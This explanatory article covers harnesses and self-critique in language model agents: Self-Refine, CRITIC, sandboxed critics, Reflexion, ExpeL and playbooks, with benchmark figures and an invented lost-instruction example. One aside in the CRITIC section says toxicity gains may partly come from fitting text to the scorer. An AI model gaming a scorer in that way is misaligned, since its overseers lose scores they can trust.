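# Self-critique and reflection in language model agents, and why they usually stop at the task

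## Language model agents and the software around the model

A language model agent is a language model that works in a loop: it acts through tools such as a command line or a web browser, receives the results, and acts again until it finishes the task or reaches a limit. Such agents fix bugs in large code repositories, operate desktop programs and carry out parts of scientific projects. Developers often add a step, usually called reflection, in which the model judges its own answer, action or whole failed attempt and then uses that judgement to try again. How much reflection can fix depends on both the model and the harness, which is the ordinary software that assembles the model's input, runs its tools and ends the run.

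"Harness" is a recent term, and *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that it has no universally accepted definition. The paper uses it for the prompts, tools, memory, verification rules, permission policies and other components between the model and its environment. Some papers call much the same thing a scaffold, runtime or pipeline. Well-known examples are the coding products Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI. Changing the harness does not change the model's weights, the numbers produced by training.

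### One turn of the loop

A language model takes in text and produces a continuation. On its own, it cannot open a file or run a command, and it retains no information from one call to the next. Anything it needs from earlier turns must therefore be included in its current input, called the context. The maximum size of the context is called the context window.

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to make a program load large files faster. At the start of each turn, the harness gives the model its standing instructions, a description of every available tool, the user's request and a record of the turns so far. The model writes some reasoning followed by a tool call, such as a command to run the program's tests, in a fixed format that the harness can parse. The harness runs the command in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a mistaken command can do little damage, and adds the output, including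 any error message, to the record for the next turn. Test output can run to thousands of lines, so the harness may shorten it first. If the model writes a final answer instead of a tool call, the harness either ends the run or checks the work first.

Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, put the same cycle into symbols. At turn $t$ the environment, here the repository and the machine that holds it, is in some condition $S_t$. The agent receives only a partial observation of it, $O_t = \Phi(S_t)$. Its memory then changes according to

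$$M_t = \mu(M_{t-1}, O_t, Z_{t-1}, E_{t-1}),$$

where $Z_{t-1}$ is the reasoning from the previous turn and $E_{t-1}$ the feedback on the previous action. From $M_t$ and $O_t$ the model samples new reasoning $Z_t$, and from $Z_t$ and $M_t$ an action $A_t$. The environment responds by moving to $S_{t+1}$ and returning feedback $E_t$.

The model's weights are used mainly in the two sampling steps. The functions $\Phi$ and $\mu$, which determine what the model receives and what it retains, are largely harness code. A harness may prompt the model to write a summary for $\mu$, but the code determines when this happens and what the summary replaces. So much of what looks from outside like the agent's perception and memory is handwritten software that could be written differently.

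The record of one run is called its trace, or trajectory. As Zhang and colleagues define it, the trace contains the messages, the tool calls and the outcomes from the verifier, a program such as a test suite that checks the result. A person or model trying to find out why a run failed usually starts with the trace.

### The four parts of a harness

*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) divides the harness into four parts that a programmer can edit separately: context and state, agent control, the action interface, and verification and recovery.

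The code that manages context and state determines what text the model receives. It assembles the instructions, keeps working notes on the current task separate from lessons from earlier tasks, and hides or shortens old tool results so that a long run fits in the context window. The harness can also replace part of the history with a summary, which engineers call compaction.

Agent control limits the number of turns in a run, switches the agent from planning to execution, and assigns subtasks to separate subagents. It also has to detect repetition, since a model will sometimes issue the same failing command over and over.

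The action interface translates the model's tool calls into shell commands, file edits or mouse clicks, and trims the raw results into something the model can use. Seemingly trivial design choices in this interface affect how capable the model appears. For example, if every shell command starts in a fresh process, a change of directory in one turn is lost by the next, and a model that relies on the new directory will look incompetent.

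Verification and recovery happen mostly when the agent signals that it has finished. The harness can then run the tests, a linter (a program that flags suspicious code) or a visual check, and add any failures to the context for the agent to fix.

The division is partly a convenience. Shah and Kathrotia mention a finer one with five modules, which separates formatting a single tool result from managing the whole history. The parts also depend on each other. For example, a check before stopping is of little use if the context code then cuts the error message that the check produced.

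Drawing on earlier evaluations, Shah and Kathrotia report that when the same model runs in several production harnesses, its most common failures depend on the design of the harness rather than the model family. In one harness the model may stop before testing its work, while in another it overflows its context window. The number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) per solved task can differ tenfold.

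### State, and a lost instruction

The state of a run is everything that determines how likely each possible next action is: the text in the context, any stored notes, the files on disk, and the step the agent has reached. The same state can lead to different actions because the model samples its output. Arunkumar and colleagues use separate symbols for the environment and for memory, but both belong to the state of the run because a change in either can alter the next action. A state transition is the change from one state to the next. It happens when the model writes a message, a tool edits a file, or the harness adds, cuts or rewrites text in the context.

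Transitions of this last kind are easy to overlook. In an invented example, the coding agent from above is working on a library with a function named `load`, which many outside programs call. The function's name and arguments are part of the library's public interface, and changing them would break those programs. The user has written, "Make `load` faster on large files, and do not change the public interface." For thirty turns the agent measures where the time goes and rewrites an internal parsing routine, without changing the name or arguments of `load`. By then the history has nearly filled the context window. The harness has the model summarise the request and turns 1 to 25, replaces them with the summary, and keeps the last five turns word for word. The summary covers the goal, the edits so far and one test that is still slow, but omits the instruction not to change the public interface.

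| Part of the state | Before the shortening | After the shortening |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions and tool descriptions | Complete | Complete |
| User's request | "Make `load` faster on large files, and do not change the public interface" | "Goal: make `load` faster on large files" |
| History in the context | Turns 1 to 30 in full | Summary of turns 1 to 25; turns 26 to 30 in full |
| Files on disk | New parsing routine; `load` takes its old arguments | The same |
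| Stored notes | None | None |
| Position in the run | Turn 30 complete, one test still slow | The same |

At turn 31 the model makes loading faster by adding a required argument to `load` for the size of the file. The agent updates every call to `load` inside the repository, the tests pass, and the harness ends the run. The outside programs break when their owners install the new version.

No file changed between the two columns of the table. The edit at turn 31 was sensible given the text the model had received. The model may still deserve some of the blame, since a careful programmer might have suspected that outsiders call `load`, and a better summary would have kept the ban. But the weakness is in the harness. As long as it lets a summary replace the user's own words, instructions in other tasks can disappear in the same way. Shah and Kathrotia list a constraint lost in compaction as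 a harness fault, along with an edit tool that rejects a correct fix because of its format and a loop that exits before the tests have run.

A programmer could repair this fault in any of the four parts. The context code could keep the user's request unchanged through every compaction. The edit tool could block changes to a public function without permission, or agent control could pause the run and ask the user. A check before stopping could compare the interface with the original. These repairs don't change the model and aren't specific to `load`.

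Finding the fault afterwards is harder than fixing it. A trace records messages, tool calls and verifier outcomes, but it may not record compactions. Unless the harness also logs the context at each turn, someone reading the trace sees an instruction at the start and a violation at turn 31, with nothing in between to explain it.

### One model, two scores

Real harnesses lose state too, and the effect on results can be large. ARC-AGI-3, a test launched by the ARC Prize Foundation in March 2026, uses small turn-based puzzle games with no stated rules or goal. The player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, and then plan. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it in November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results* page. That run used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup, which ARC Prize uses to compare all providers on equal terms,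 according to *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report by Faisal (2026).

The two setups differ in what they carry from one turn to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, written in September 2026 about an earlier version of the model, says that the standard harness carries forward the notes the model chooses to keep. The adapted harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. The earlier version showed a similar gap, with best scores of 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on the adapted one. When ARC Prize set it to reason only briefly, the standard score fell to 17.5% while the adapted score stayed at 98.0%. Long reasoning at each turn may partly make up for lost state, because the model has to work the game out again and often can with enough effort.

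The choice of harness reverses the order of the leading models. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup with 81.2%, well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. On the results page, which lists higher scores for both models, Astra leads with 100% to Fable's 97.72%.

Because the model is the same, the 30-point gap must come from the setup. The gap can't be attributed to a single cause, though, because the adapted harness changes both how reasoning is retained and how long histories are handled. These games also depend heavily on remembering earlier moves, so the difference would probably be smaller on a task that fits in one context window. The lower score is not a mistake, since ARC Prize considers the two harnesses to measure different things and holds that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games on the standard one.

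An agent can also store state outside its context. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an agent that plays the same games with an open model. It saves confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts to files, which carry over to the next context window. The agent scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. Frieder does not credit any single component for this, and some of the gain came from training the model further.

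An earlier episode shows how hard it can be to tell a harness fault from a model weakness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) concerns GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics but scored 7.8% on the benchmark's puzzle games. In the logs, it thought at length about each move and made little progress. OpenAI's researchers then found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model could still see a list of recent moves with brief notes, but not the plans behind them. When the researchers kept the reasoning and compacted the history instead of dropping its oldest messages, the score on the public set of games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in the higher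 figure, but ARC Prize's later measurements point the same way.

People found that fault by looking beyond the agent's moves to the software that had shaped them. An agent that reflected only on its moves might have resolved to explore more carefully, then begun the next game with the same settings. Similarly, the coding agent might resolve never to change a public interface, then lose some other instruction the next time its history grows too long. A December 2025 paper claims that most agents limit their reflection to the task in this way. Several systems built in 2026, however, inspect the harness and rewrite it.

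## Critique and revision of a single output

The simplest kind of reflection deals with one output at a time. The model writes an answer, judges it, and revises it based on that judgement. This is self-critique when the same model both writes and judges, usually in separate calls with separate prompts. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of this loop that needs no training. Because the model's weights don't change between calls, any improvement has to come from the text each call receives.

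Plain resampling also uses several calls on one task, but its attempts are independent. For a task $x$, every answer comes from the same distribution $p(y \mid x)$, and a vote or a test then selects one. With critique, the second answer comes from $p(y_1 \mid x, y_0, f_0)$, where $y_0$ is the first answer and $f_0$ is the critique of it. In slides on the method, Madaan and colleagues suggest that this helps because the earlier answers show the model what not to generate. However, a mistaken critique can lead the model to abandon a correct first answer.

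Review by a different model can add abilities that the first model lacks. Madaan and colleagues found that Vicuna-13B, a small open model, solved 24.2% of grade-school maths problems alone and 40.5% when OpenAI's ChatGPT wrote the critiques and revisions. But ChatGPT solved 74.8% of the same problems by itself, so much of the gain may come from ChatGPT solving the problems rather than from the review process.

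### The three prompts of Self-Refine

Self-Refine uses one model $M$ and three prompts. With $\Vert$ for joining texts end to end, the calls are

$$y_0 = M(p_{\text{gen}} \Vert x),$$

$$f_t = M(p_{\text{fb}} \Vert x \Vert y_t),$$

$$y_{t+1} = M(p_{\text{refine}} \Vert x \Vert y_0 \Vert f_0 \Vert \dots \Vert y_t \Vert f_t).$$

The generation prompt $p_{\text{gen}}$ contains a few worked examples, each with an input and an output. The examples in the feedback prompt $p_{\text{fb}}$ add a critique, and those in the refinement prompt $p_{\text{refine}}$ add both a critique and an improved output. Madaan and colleagues wanted critiques to be specific (naming the phrase or line at fault) and actionable (proposing a change).

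In one example from Self-Refine, the task is to write a function that adds the numbers from 1 to N. The first call returns a program that loops through the numbers. The feedback call receives the task and this program, and returns a comment that the loop is slow and that the formula $n(n+1)/2$ would be better. The refinement call receives the task, the program and the comment, and returns a version that uses the formula. If the process repeats, the next feedback call receives the new program but not the old comment. Only the refinement call receives the whole history, to keep the model from repeating its mistakes.

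The loop ends after a fixed number of rounds, usually at most four, or earlier if the critique contains a stop signal such as a high enough score. Four full rounds take nine model calls: one to generate, four to criticise and four to revise. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) accordingly classes Self-Refine with methods that improve answers by using more computation while answering.

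By default the harness returns the last version, which is not always the best. In one run of a task that involved inventing acronyms, the model rated its four successive versions 11, 17, 12 and 17 out of 25. The score fell at the third version because it was harder to pronounce than the second. For that task the harness returns the version with the highest score.

### Gains in 2023

Madaan and colleagues tested three OpenAI models of the time on seven tasks. Each cell below gives the score for the model's direct output, then the score with Self-Refine.

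| Task | What the score counts | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | Comparisons won, % | 8.8 → 30.4 | 11.4 → 43.2 | 3.8 → 36.2 |
| Replying in a conversation | Comparisons won, % | 36.4 → 63.6 | 40.1 → 59.9 | 25.4 → 74.6 |
| Inventing acronyms | Comparisons won, % | 41.6 → 56.4 | 27.2 → 37.2 | 30.4 → 56.0 |
| Making code readable | Well-named variables, % | 37.4 → 51.3 | 27.7 → 63.1 | 27.4 → 56.2 |
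| Making code faster | Programs optimised, % | 14.8 → 23.0 | 23.9 → 27.5 | 27.3 → 36.0 |
| Writing a sentence with 20 to 30 given concepts | Coverage, % | 28.0 → 37.0 | 44.0 → 67.0 | 15.0 → 45.0 |
| Grade-school maths | Problems solved, % | 64.1 → 64.1 | 74.8 → 75.0 | 92.9 → 93.1 |

Madaan and colleagues report an average improvement of about 20 points, but that average combines two kinds of measurement. In the first three rows, a language model compared the direct output with the revised one, and the two figures are the shares of comparisons that each won. GPT-4's increase from 25.4 to 74.6 in conversation means the judge preferred the revised reply about three times in four. Human judges also preferred GPT-4's revised replies, choosing them in 54% of cases and the direct replies in 16%, with the rest tied. The gains in code speed and concept coverage are easier to interpret because they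 measure a change in the output itself.

Specific critiques helped more on some tasks than on others. When ChatGPT optimised code, it scored 27.5 with specific critiques, 26.0 with generic ones such as "Improve the efficiency of the code", and 24.8 when it revised with no critique. For sentiment reversal, the scores were 43.2, 31.2 and 0. Early rounds of revision helped most. Averaged over the three models, coverage of the given concepts rose from 29.0 to 40.3 in the first round, to 46.7 in the second and to 49.7 in the third.

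Madaan and colleagues also checked whether the loop helps only because it produces more outputs. They drew four independent samples from ChatGPT, and human judges preferred the Self-Refine output to all four. This is decent evidence that the critique itself helps, although a full loop takes more than twice as many model calls as drawing four samples.

Mathematics was the exception. ChatGPT's critique amounted to "everything looks good" for 94% of the problems, so there was rarely anything to revise. When Madaan and colleagues added an oracle that correctly told the model whether its answer was wrong, GPT-3.5 rose from 64.1% to 68.9%, ChatGPT from 74.8% to 76.2%, and GPT-4 from 92.9% to 93.8%. GPT-4 had little room to improve on these problems. The two weaker models had more, but they still gained almost nothing from critiquing their answers without the oracle.

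A manual reading of 70 code and maths samples also traced most of the failures to the critique. Among the 35 failures, the critique proposed a wrong fix in 61% of cases and misidentified where the error was in 33%. In the remaining 6%, the critique was good but the model carried it out badly.

### Critique that uses tools

If a model fails to detect an error in its answer, outside evidence may help. *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) lets the model use a tool while it writes its critique. The tool is a search engine for factual questions, a Python interpreter for maths, and, for toxic language, Perspective, a service that scores how offensive a text is. After the first answer, the harness adds a question such as "What's the problem with the above answer?" and pastes the tool's results into the critique. If the model classes the answer as correct in its critique, the loop stops. Otherwise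 the model writes a new answer from the task, the old answer and the critique, and the harness can repeat the cycle.

One of their maths examples takes two rounds of revision. The task is to find the number of guests at which two party venues cost the same, when one charges 200 dollars plus 5 dollars a head for food and the other charges 25 dollars a head with food included. The model first writes a program with an undefined variable. The harness runs the program and adds the interpreter's error message to the context. The model's critique identifies the undefined variable and an error in the equation. The second program runs, but divides 200 by 25 + 5 and returns 6.67. The second critique is that the number of guests should be whole, and the third program divides 200 by 25 − 5 to get the right answer, 10.

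The interpreter never reported that the formula was wrong. It returned a number that happened to look absurd, and the model acted on the clue. Another program in the paper calculates that 55% of a dance class takes hip-hop, when the right figure is 60%. Because 55% is a plausible share, the critique approves the program line by line. (The model then rewrites it anyway and gets 60%.)

A search tool can supply facts that the model lacks. When asked for the chief fire officer of Hertfordshire, the model named Darryl Keen. It then searched, found that Keen had retired in July 2021 and that Alex Woodman had been appointed that September, and corrected its answer. The correction counted as wrong on the test because the answer key still listed Keen.

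To isolate the tool's contribution, Gou and colleagues ran the same loop without it, so the model had to rely on its own judgement. These are the results for ChatGPT.

| Test | First answer | Critique with tool | Critique without tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ, factual questions (F1) | 64.3 | 74.9 | 67.3 |
| TriviaQA, factual questions (F1) | 79.2 | 81.7 | 79.9 |
| HotpotQA, questions that combine several facts (F1) | 42.8 | 52.9 | 46.1 |
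| GSM8k, grade-school maths (% solved) | 72.5 | 78.2 | 77.0 |
| SVAMP, arithmetic word problems (% solved) | 82.0 | 83.3 | 82.0 |
| TabMWP, maths with tables (% solved) | 75.0 | 89.0 | 87.0 |
| Chance of a toxic text among 25 continuations | 0.192 | 0.040 | 0.223 |

F1 measures the word overlap between an answer and the reference answer. On the three sets of factual questions, critique with search raised F1 by an average of 7.7 points, and critique without search raised it by 2.3. On the toxicity test, critique improved results greatly with the tool, Perspective, but made them slightly worse without it. Perspective supplied both the critiques and the final scores, so some of the improvement may come from fitting the text to the scorer.

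Gou and colleagues conclude that outside feedback is crucial, though their maths results support this less strongly than their other results. ChatGPT gained 7.0 points on average with the interpreter and 5.5 without it. The older text-davinci-003 depended more on the interpreter. Its GSM8k score rose from 70.1% to 72.2% with the interpreter and fell to 68.3% without it. Gou and colleagues also cite a result for Self-Refine on the same problems with Codex, an OpenAI code model. The score fell from 71.3% to 26.7% when the model itself decided which answers to revise, and rose to 76.2% when an oracle decided.

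Even with a tool, revision breaks some correct answers. On GSM8k, the loop fixed 117 of the 363 initial programs that were wrong and broke 41 of the 956 that were right. It repaired 57% of the programs that had produced an absurd value but only 27% of those with a hidden reasoning error, which fits the party and dance examples.

The loop's advantage over resampling also varied by model. Gou and colleagues compared the two in a test where the harness revised only wrong answers, and resampling meant drawing new answers and keeping the one closest to the reference. On average, the loop scored 3.3 points higher on exact match with ChatGPT and 4.5 points higher with text-davinci-003. With the two larger versions of LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta, resampling did better on two of the three question sets. Both methods used the answer key, so these results don't show what a user would get in practice.

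### A critic in a copy of the environment

An agent's output is often an action that has already changed something, such as a file or a shopping basket. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) points out that the state of an environment is hard to verify when an agent knows it only through text, and that running code gives a firmer basis for judging what an action achieved. An agent's critic should therefore be able to inspect the environment as well as the transcript.

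Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) built such a critic in *From Uncertainty to Action*. At a chosen step, the harness copies the environment and starts the critic inside the copy. The critic is the agent's own model, instructed to stop pursuing the task and check the work so far against the live state. It can take as many steps as it needs, but must "only read; change nothing". It writes a critique that covers the task's requirements and whether the agent's assumptions are true, then gives a verdict of correct or incorrect. If the verdict is incorrect, the critic also proposes a better next step as a block of code, and the harness inserts the critique and the code into the agent's context before the agent continues. If the critic finds nothing wrong, the agent gets no message.

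The ban on changes is only an instruction in the prompt, which the model could disobey. The copy protects the real run, since a stray edit by the critic would not reach it.

To find out when such help is worth having, Li and colleagues took 1,864 recorded runs and intervened at every step except the last, with the critic and three other kinds of help in turn. They let the agent finish each time, which produced about 82,000 continuations. The effect of help $m$ at step $t$ of a run $\tau$ is

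$$\Delta_m(\tau, t) = S(\tau^{m,t}) - S(\tau),$$

where $S$ is the final score between 0 and 1, and $\tau^{m,t}$ is the run with the intervention. A successful run already has the full score, so help can only lower it. On AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps, all four kinds lowered the average score of successful runs when given at a random step. The largest average drop was 0.14 for one agent model, Gemma-4-31B, and 0.32 for the other, Qwen3.6-35B.

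Because of this risk, Li and colleagues trained a monitor to decide from signs of the model's uncertainty whether and where to intervene. The next table shows Gemma's gains, in points, over a run with no help. The other two benchmarks are ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text, and WebShop, a simulated online store. In each cell, the first figure is for a harness that lets the run finish and then rolls it back to the chosen step, and the second is for one that intervenes during the run.

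| Help given to the agent | AppWorld | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic in a copy of the environment | 2.2 / 0.2 | 5.6 / 2.7 | 5.1 / 4.2 |
| The model's own reflection, without a copy | 0.8 / 1.0 | 8.0 / 1.8 | 2.6 / 0.2 |
| Next action from a stronger model | 1.9 / 1.5 | 5.5 / 3.1 | 4.6 / 3.7 |
| Advice based on a note of past failures | 4.5 / 4.6 | 10.7 / 8.1 | 5.5 / 5.8 |

The critic helped in all six settings and beat plain reflection in four. But advice from a note of past failures, similar to the stored lessons in Reflexion, beat the critic in all six. Some of the critic's gain is probably due to resampling. When Li and colleagues rolled Gemma's finished runs back to a step chosen by a trained monitor and let them continue with no message, scores rose by 4.6 points on ALFWorld and 2.4 on WebShop.

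The critic's token use isn't especially high. With Gemma on AppWorld, its own calls used about 6,300 tokens per intervention, or 10.5% of all tokens used in intervening, compared with 2,261 for reflection. With Qwen, it used about 20,000 tokens but averaged only 1.06 model calls. An agent needs at least one call to look something up and another to judge the result, which suggests that Qwen mostly gave its verdict without inspecting the apps.

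### The lost instruction under critique

In the earlier example, a summary omitted the user's ban on changing the public interface, and at turn 31 the coding agent added a required argument to `load`. Suppose the harness had prompted for a critique before ending the run.

In Self-Refine, Madaan and colleagues put the original task $x$ into every call, so the feedback call would include both the ban and the new argument. The feedback would probably identify the conflict, and the revision could read the file's size from disk instead of requiring the caller to supply it. But a long-running harness may well take the task from the current context, where it now reads "Goal: make `load` faster on large files". The edit meets that goal, so the critique might only suggest a further speed-up. A capable model might still flag the risk to outside callers, or it might judge the change complete because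 the agent had updated every call in the repository.

A critic in a copy of the repository could gather much better evidence. It could compare the arguments of `load` with those in the last release, or run a small program written for the old version and see it fail. This would establish that the edit breaks existing programs, but not that the user had forbidden it, because the ban was in a message and not in any file. Under Li and colleagues' brief, the critic must verify "the work above", and in this harness the text above would be the summary. The critic might well time the function, run the tests and judge the work correct. With the user's original words, it could treat the ban as a requirement and show that the edit violates it.

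Even if either critique catches the mistake, the agent repairs only `load`, and the harness keeps shortening histories as before. Critique may also make the next summary happen sooner, since each comment and revision takes up room in the context. The objection to the new argument is also part of the history, so if a later summary omits it, the agent may make the same edit again.

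## Written lessons carried from one attempt to the next

An agent can carry lessons from one attempt to the next, whereas a critique of a single output usually has no further use once that output is final. After a failed attempt, the model writes a short note on what went wrong, and the harness places the note in the context of the next attempt. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) described an early version of this method, which later systems extended from one task to many.

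### The Reflexion loop

Reflexion divides the work among three roles. The actor $M_a$ attempts the task. The evaluator $M_e$ scores the attempt, and may be a language model, a handwritten rule, a set of tests or a comparison with a reference answer. The self-reflection model $M_{sr}$ reads the trace, the score and any earlier lessons, then writes a new lesson. The harness stores the lessons in a memory $mem$ that holds at most $\Omega$ of them, usually one to three, so that they fit in the context window.

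With $\tau_t$ for the trace of attempt $t$, $r_t$ for its score and $sr_t$ for the lesson, the loop runs as follows.

1. Start with an empty memory and $t = 0$.
2. Run the actor on the task with $mem$ in its context, and record $\tau_t$.
3. Compute the score $r_t = M_e(\tau_t)$.
4. Stop if the attempt passes or no attempts remain.
5. Write the lesson $sr_t = M_{sr}(\tau_t, r_t, mem)$.
6. Add $sr_t$ to $mem$, and drop the oldest lesson if there are now more than $\Omega$.
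7. Reset the environment, add 1 to $t$, and return to step 2.

Shinn and colleagues present this as a form of reinforcement learning, which normally adjusts a model's weights to earn a higher reward. Reflexion keeps the weights fixed and changes only the memory.

One example comes from ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. The agent has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. After searching some drawers, it reaches desk 1, which holds both a mug and a lamp, and takes the mug. It overlooks the lamp, walks to desk 2, and writes that it has found a lamp there, although the environment lists none. It tries twice to use this lamp, nothing happens, and the run fails. In its lesson, the agent writes, "I should have looked for the desklamp first, then looked for the mug," and notes that the lamp is on desk 1. On the second attempt it goes straight to desk 1, takes the mug, turns on the lamp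 and succeeds.

The diagnosis in this lesson looks wrong. The order of the search did not cause the failure, and the agent picks up the mug first on the second attempt too. The useful part was the lamp's location, which was still correct because the harness had reset the same room. It would not have helped in a different room.

### Reflexion's results and ablation

For the full ALFWorld test, Shinn and colleagues ran a GPT-3 agent in 134 environments. The agent used ReAct, a format in which the model alternates written reasoning with actions. A rule triggered reflection when the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. Over 12 rounds of learning, the agent solved 130 of the 134 tasks. An agent that restarted without writing lessons stopped improving after six or seven attempts and scored 22 percentage points lower. The score counts a task as solved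 once any attempt succeeds, so extra attempts could not lower it.

On 100 questions from HotpotQA, the evaluator was an oracle that checked each answer against the reference and returned whether it was right. Written lessons raised the accuracy of GPT-4, with ReAct and a Wikipedia search tool, from 39% to 51%, and that of GPT-3.5 from 26% to 38%. Retrying without lessons fixed none of the questions the agent had failed the first time, even though the model sampled its answers with some randomness. In a variant where the agent received the relevant passages, Shinn and colleagues also tried showing it the trace of its last attempt, and adding a written lesson to the trace raised accuracy by another 8 points.

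In the programming experiments, the evaluator had no answer key and instead ran up to six unit tests that the model wrote itself. On HumanEval, a set of short Python functions, GPT-4's score rose from 80.1% to 91.0%, a record at the time. On MBPP, a similar set, it fell from 80.1% to 77.1%. The results differed because the model's tests missed more errors on MBPP, where 16.3% of the programs that passed them were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. When a wrong program passes, the loop ends before the model can write a lesson about the error.

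To separate the two ingredients, Shinn and colleagues removed each in turn on the 50 hardest HumanEval problems, translated into the language Rust.

| Version | Runs its own tests | Writes a lesson | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | No | No | 60% |
| Without test execution | No | Yes | 52% |
| Without reflection | Yes | No | 60% |
| Full Reflexion | Yes | Yes | 68% |

Without tests, the agent could not tell when a program was already correct, so it kept editing and broke working code. When it had tests but no written lesson, it saw the failures but did not fix them correctly. The pattern is plausible, but each 8-point difference is only four problems out of 50, and a second run could easily change it.

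Written lessons didn't always help. On WebShop, the simulated store, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four attempts because the agent showed no improvement and its reflections were unhelpful. A weaker open model, starchat-beta, scored 26% on HumanEval with and without Reflexion.

### How much a second try explains

Some second attempts succeed without a lesson, so a lesson deserves credit only for what it adds to a plain retry. Renze and Guven (2024), in *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents*, measured this with nine models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from ten exams. Each model answered every question once. For each wrong answer, the model saw the question, its reasoning and the correct answer, and wrote several kinds of reflection. A program removed the letters and wording of the answer options from the reflections, and the model answered again with one kind of reflection in its context.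 In the plain retry, the model was told only that its first answer was wrong.

The last column below averages the results that Renze and Guven give for the nine models.

| What the model received before its second answer | GPT-4, % correct | Average of nine models, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| (First answer) | 78.6 | 62.0 |
| Only the news that it was wrong | 82.7 | 69.6 |
| Keywords for the type of error | 83.2 | 71.3 |
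| General advice for similar problems | 84.0 | 71.6 |
| Instructions for solving this problem | 84.9 | 72.1 |
| An explanation of the error | 87.6 | 76.1 |
| A worked solution | 92.5 | 78.0 |
| All of these together | 93.2 | 79.6 |
| All of these, with nothing blanked out | 97.1 | 87.7 |

Of these, general advice is the closest to a lesson that could help on a different question. It gained 9.6 points on average, but a plain retry accounts for 7.6 of them. Explanations and worked solutions gained much more, but the model could see the correct answer when it wrote them. Renze and Guven acknowledge that such texts point towards the answer even after the answer itself is blanked out. The benefit also varied by model. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, a worked solution did little better than a retry (81.8% against 81.3%), and for Cohere's Command R+, general advice did slightly worse than a retry.

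Even the plain retry depended on an oracle, because the harness retried only the wrong answers, and a user's agent would not normally know which those were. GPT-4 corrected 41 of its 214 wrong answers, or 19%, while a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time. Renze and Guven report that every gain was statistically significant, but because the retry could not make a correct answer wrong, about a dozen corrections in 1,000 questions would have been enough for significance on their test.

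Multiple choice also favours retries because there are few answers to choose from. On HotpotQA, where the agent had to produce the answer itself, Shinn and colleagues found no gain from retries alone and a clear gain from lessons. Lessons therefore probably account for more of the improvement on open-ended tasks, though how much more depends on the task and on what the lesson may contain.

Results with newer models are mixed. In *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) tested Reflexion with GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and other models on commands that involve several household devices. Reflexion improved only marginally on models they had already optimised with training examples. It showed more promise on a small set of failure scenarios, such as power cuts and lost network connections. Their agent reflects after individual actions within a single run,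 so it doesn't get to apply its lessons from a fresh start. Li and colleagues, as described earlier, had more success with advice based on a note of past failures.

### Rules that outlast the task

Reflexion's lessons apply to one task, and the agent starts each new task with an empty memory. *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) keeps lessons across tasks. Its agent first works through a set of training tasks, using Reflexion to retry the ones it fails, and records every attempt. A second model, GPT-4, then compares a failed attempt with a successful one at the same task, or looks for patterns shared by a group of successful attempts, and edits a list of rules based on what it finds.

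Four operations change the rules and their importance counts. ADD creates a rule with a count of two, EDIT rewrites a rule and raises its count by one, UPVOTE raises the count, and DOWNVOTE lowers it. The harness deletes any rule whose count reaches zero. The prompt requires general rules that do not mention particular attempts. One rule was to consider an item's nature and typical use when searching for it. The agent then looked for a pan on the stove instead of in the drawers.

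At test time the agent gets one attempt at each new task. Its context includes the whole list of rules and the traces of the most similar successes from training. The success rates below are with GPT-3.5 as the actor.

| Agent | HotpotQA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct, with no lessons | 28% | 40% |
| Rules only | 36% | 50% |
| Similar successes only | 31% | 55% |
| Both (ExpeL) | 39% | 59% |
| Reflexion after three retries | 40% | 54% |

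ExpeL had only one attempt at each test task, so a lucky second try can't explain its gains. This makes them better evidence for written lessons than a score that improves over repeated attempts at the same task. GPT-4 also used a few examples to adapt rules learned on HotpotQA to FEVER, a set of claims to verify. The adapted rules raised the score there from 63% to 70%.

Reflexion's notes were a poor source of rules. When Zhao and colleagues gave them to the rule-writing model along with the traces, the HotpotQA score fell from 39% to 29%, barely above ReAct alone. They suspect that some of the notes contained invented explanations, as the mug and lamp example also seems to. Comparing a failed attempt with a successful one gives the model more reliable evidence.

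### Playbooks in Agentic Context Engineering

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) develops the rule list into a "playbook", a long document of strategies, facts about tools and common mistakes. Its method, ACE, uses the same model in three roles. The generator attempts tasks and marks which playbook entries helped or misled it. The reflector extracts lessons from the trace, and the curator turns them into new entries. Each entry has an identifier and counts of how often it was helpful or harmful. Ordinary code merges the new entries into the playbook and removes near-duplicates.

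Adding entries one at a time is meant to prevent a failure that Zhang and colleagues call context collapse. They observed it in Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier method in which the model rewrites its whole memory after each task. On AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated apps, that memory had grown to 18,282 tokens and the agent was scoring 66.7%. At the next rewrite, the model shortened the memory to 122 tokens and the score dropped to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no memory. The compaction that lost the user's instruction about `load` failed in the same way.

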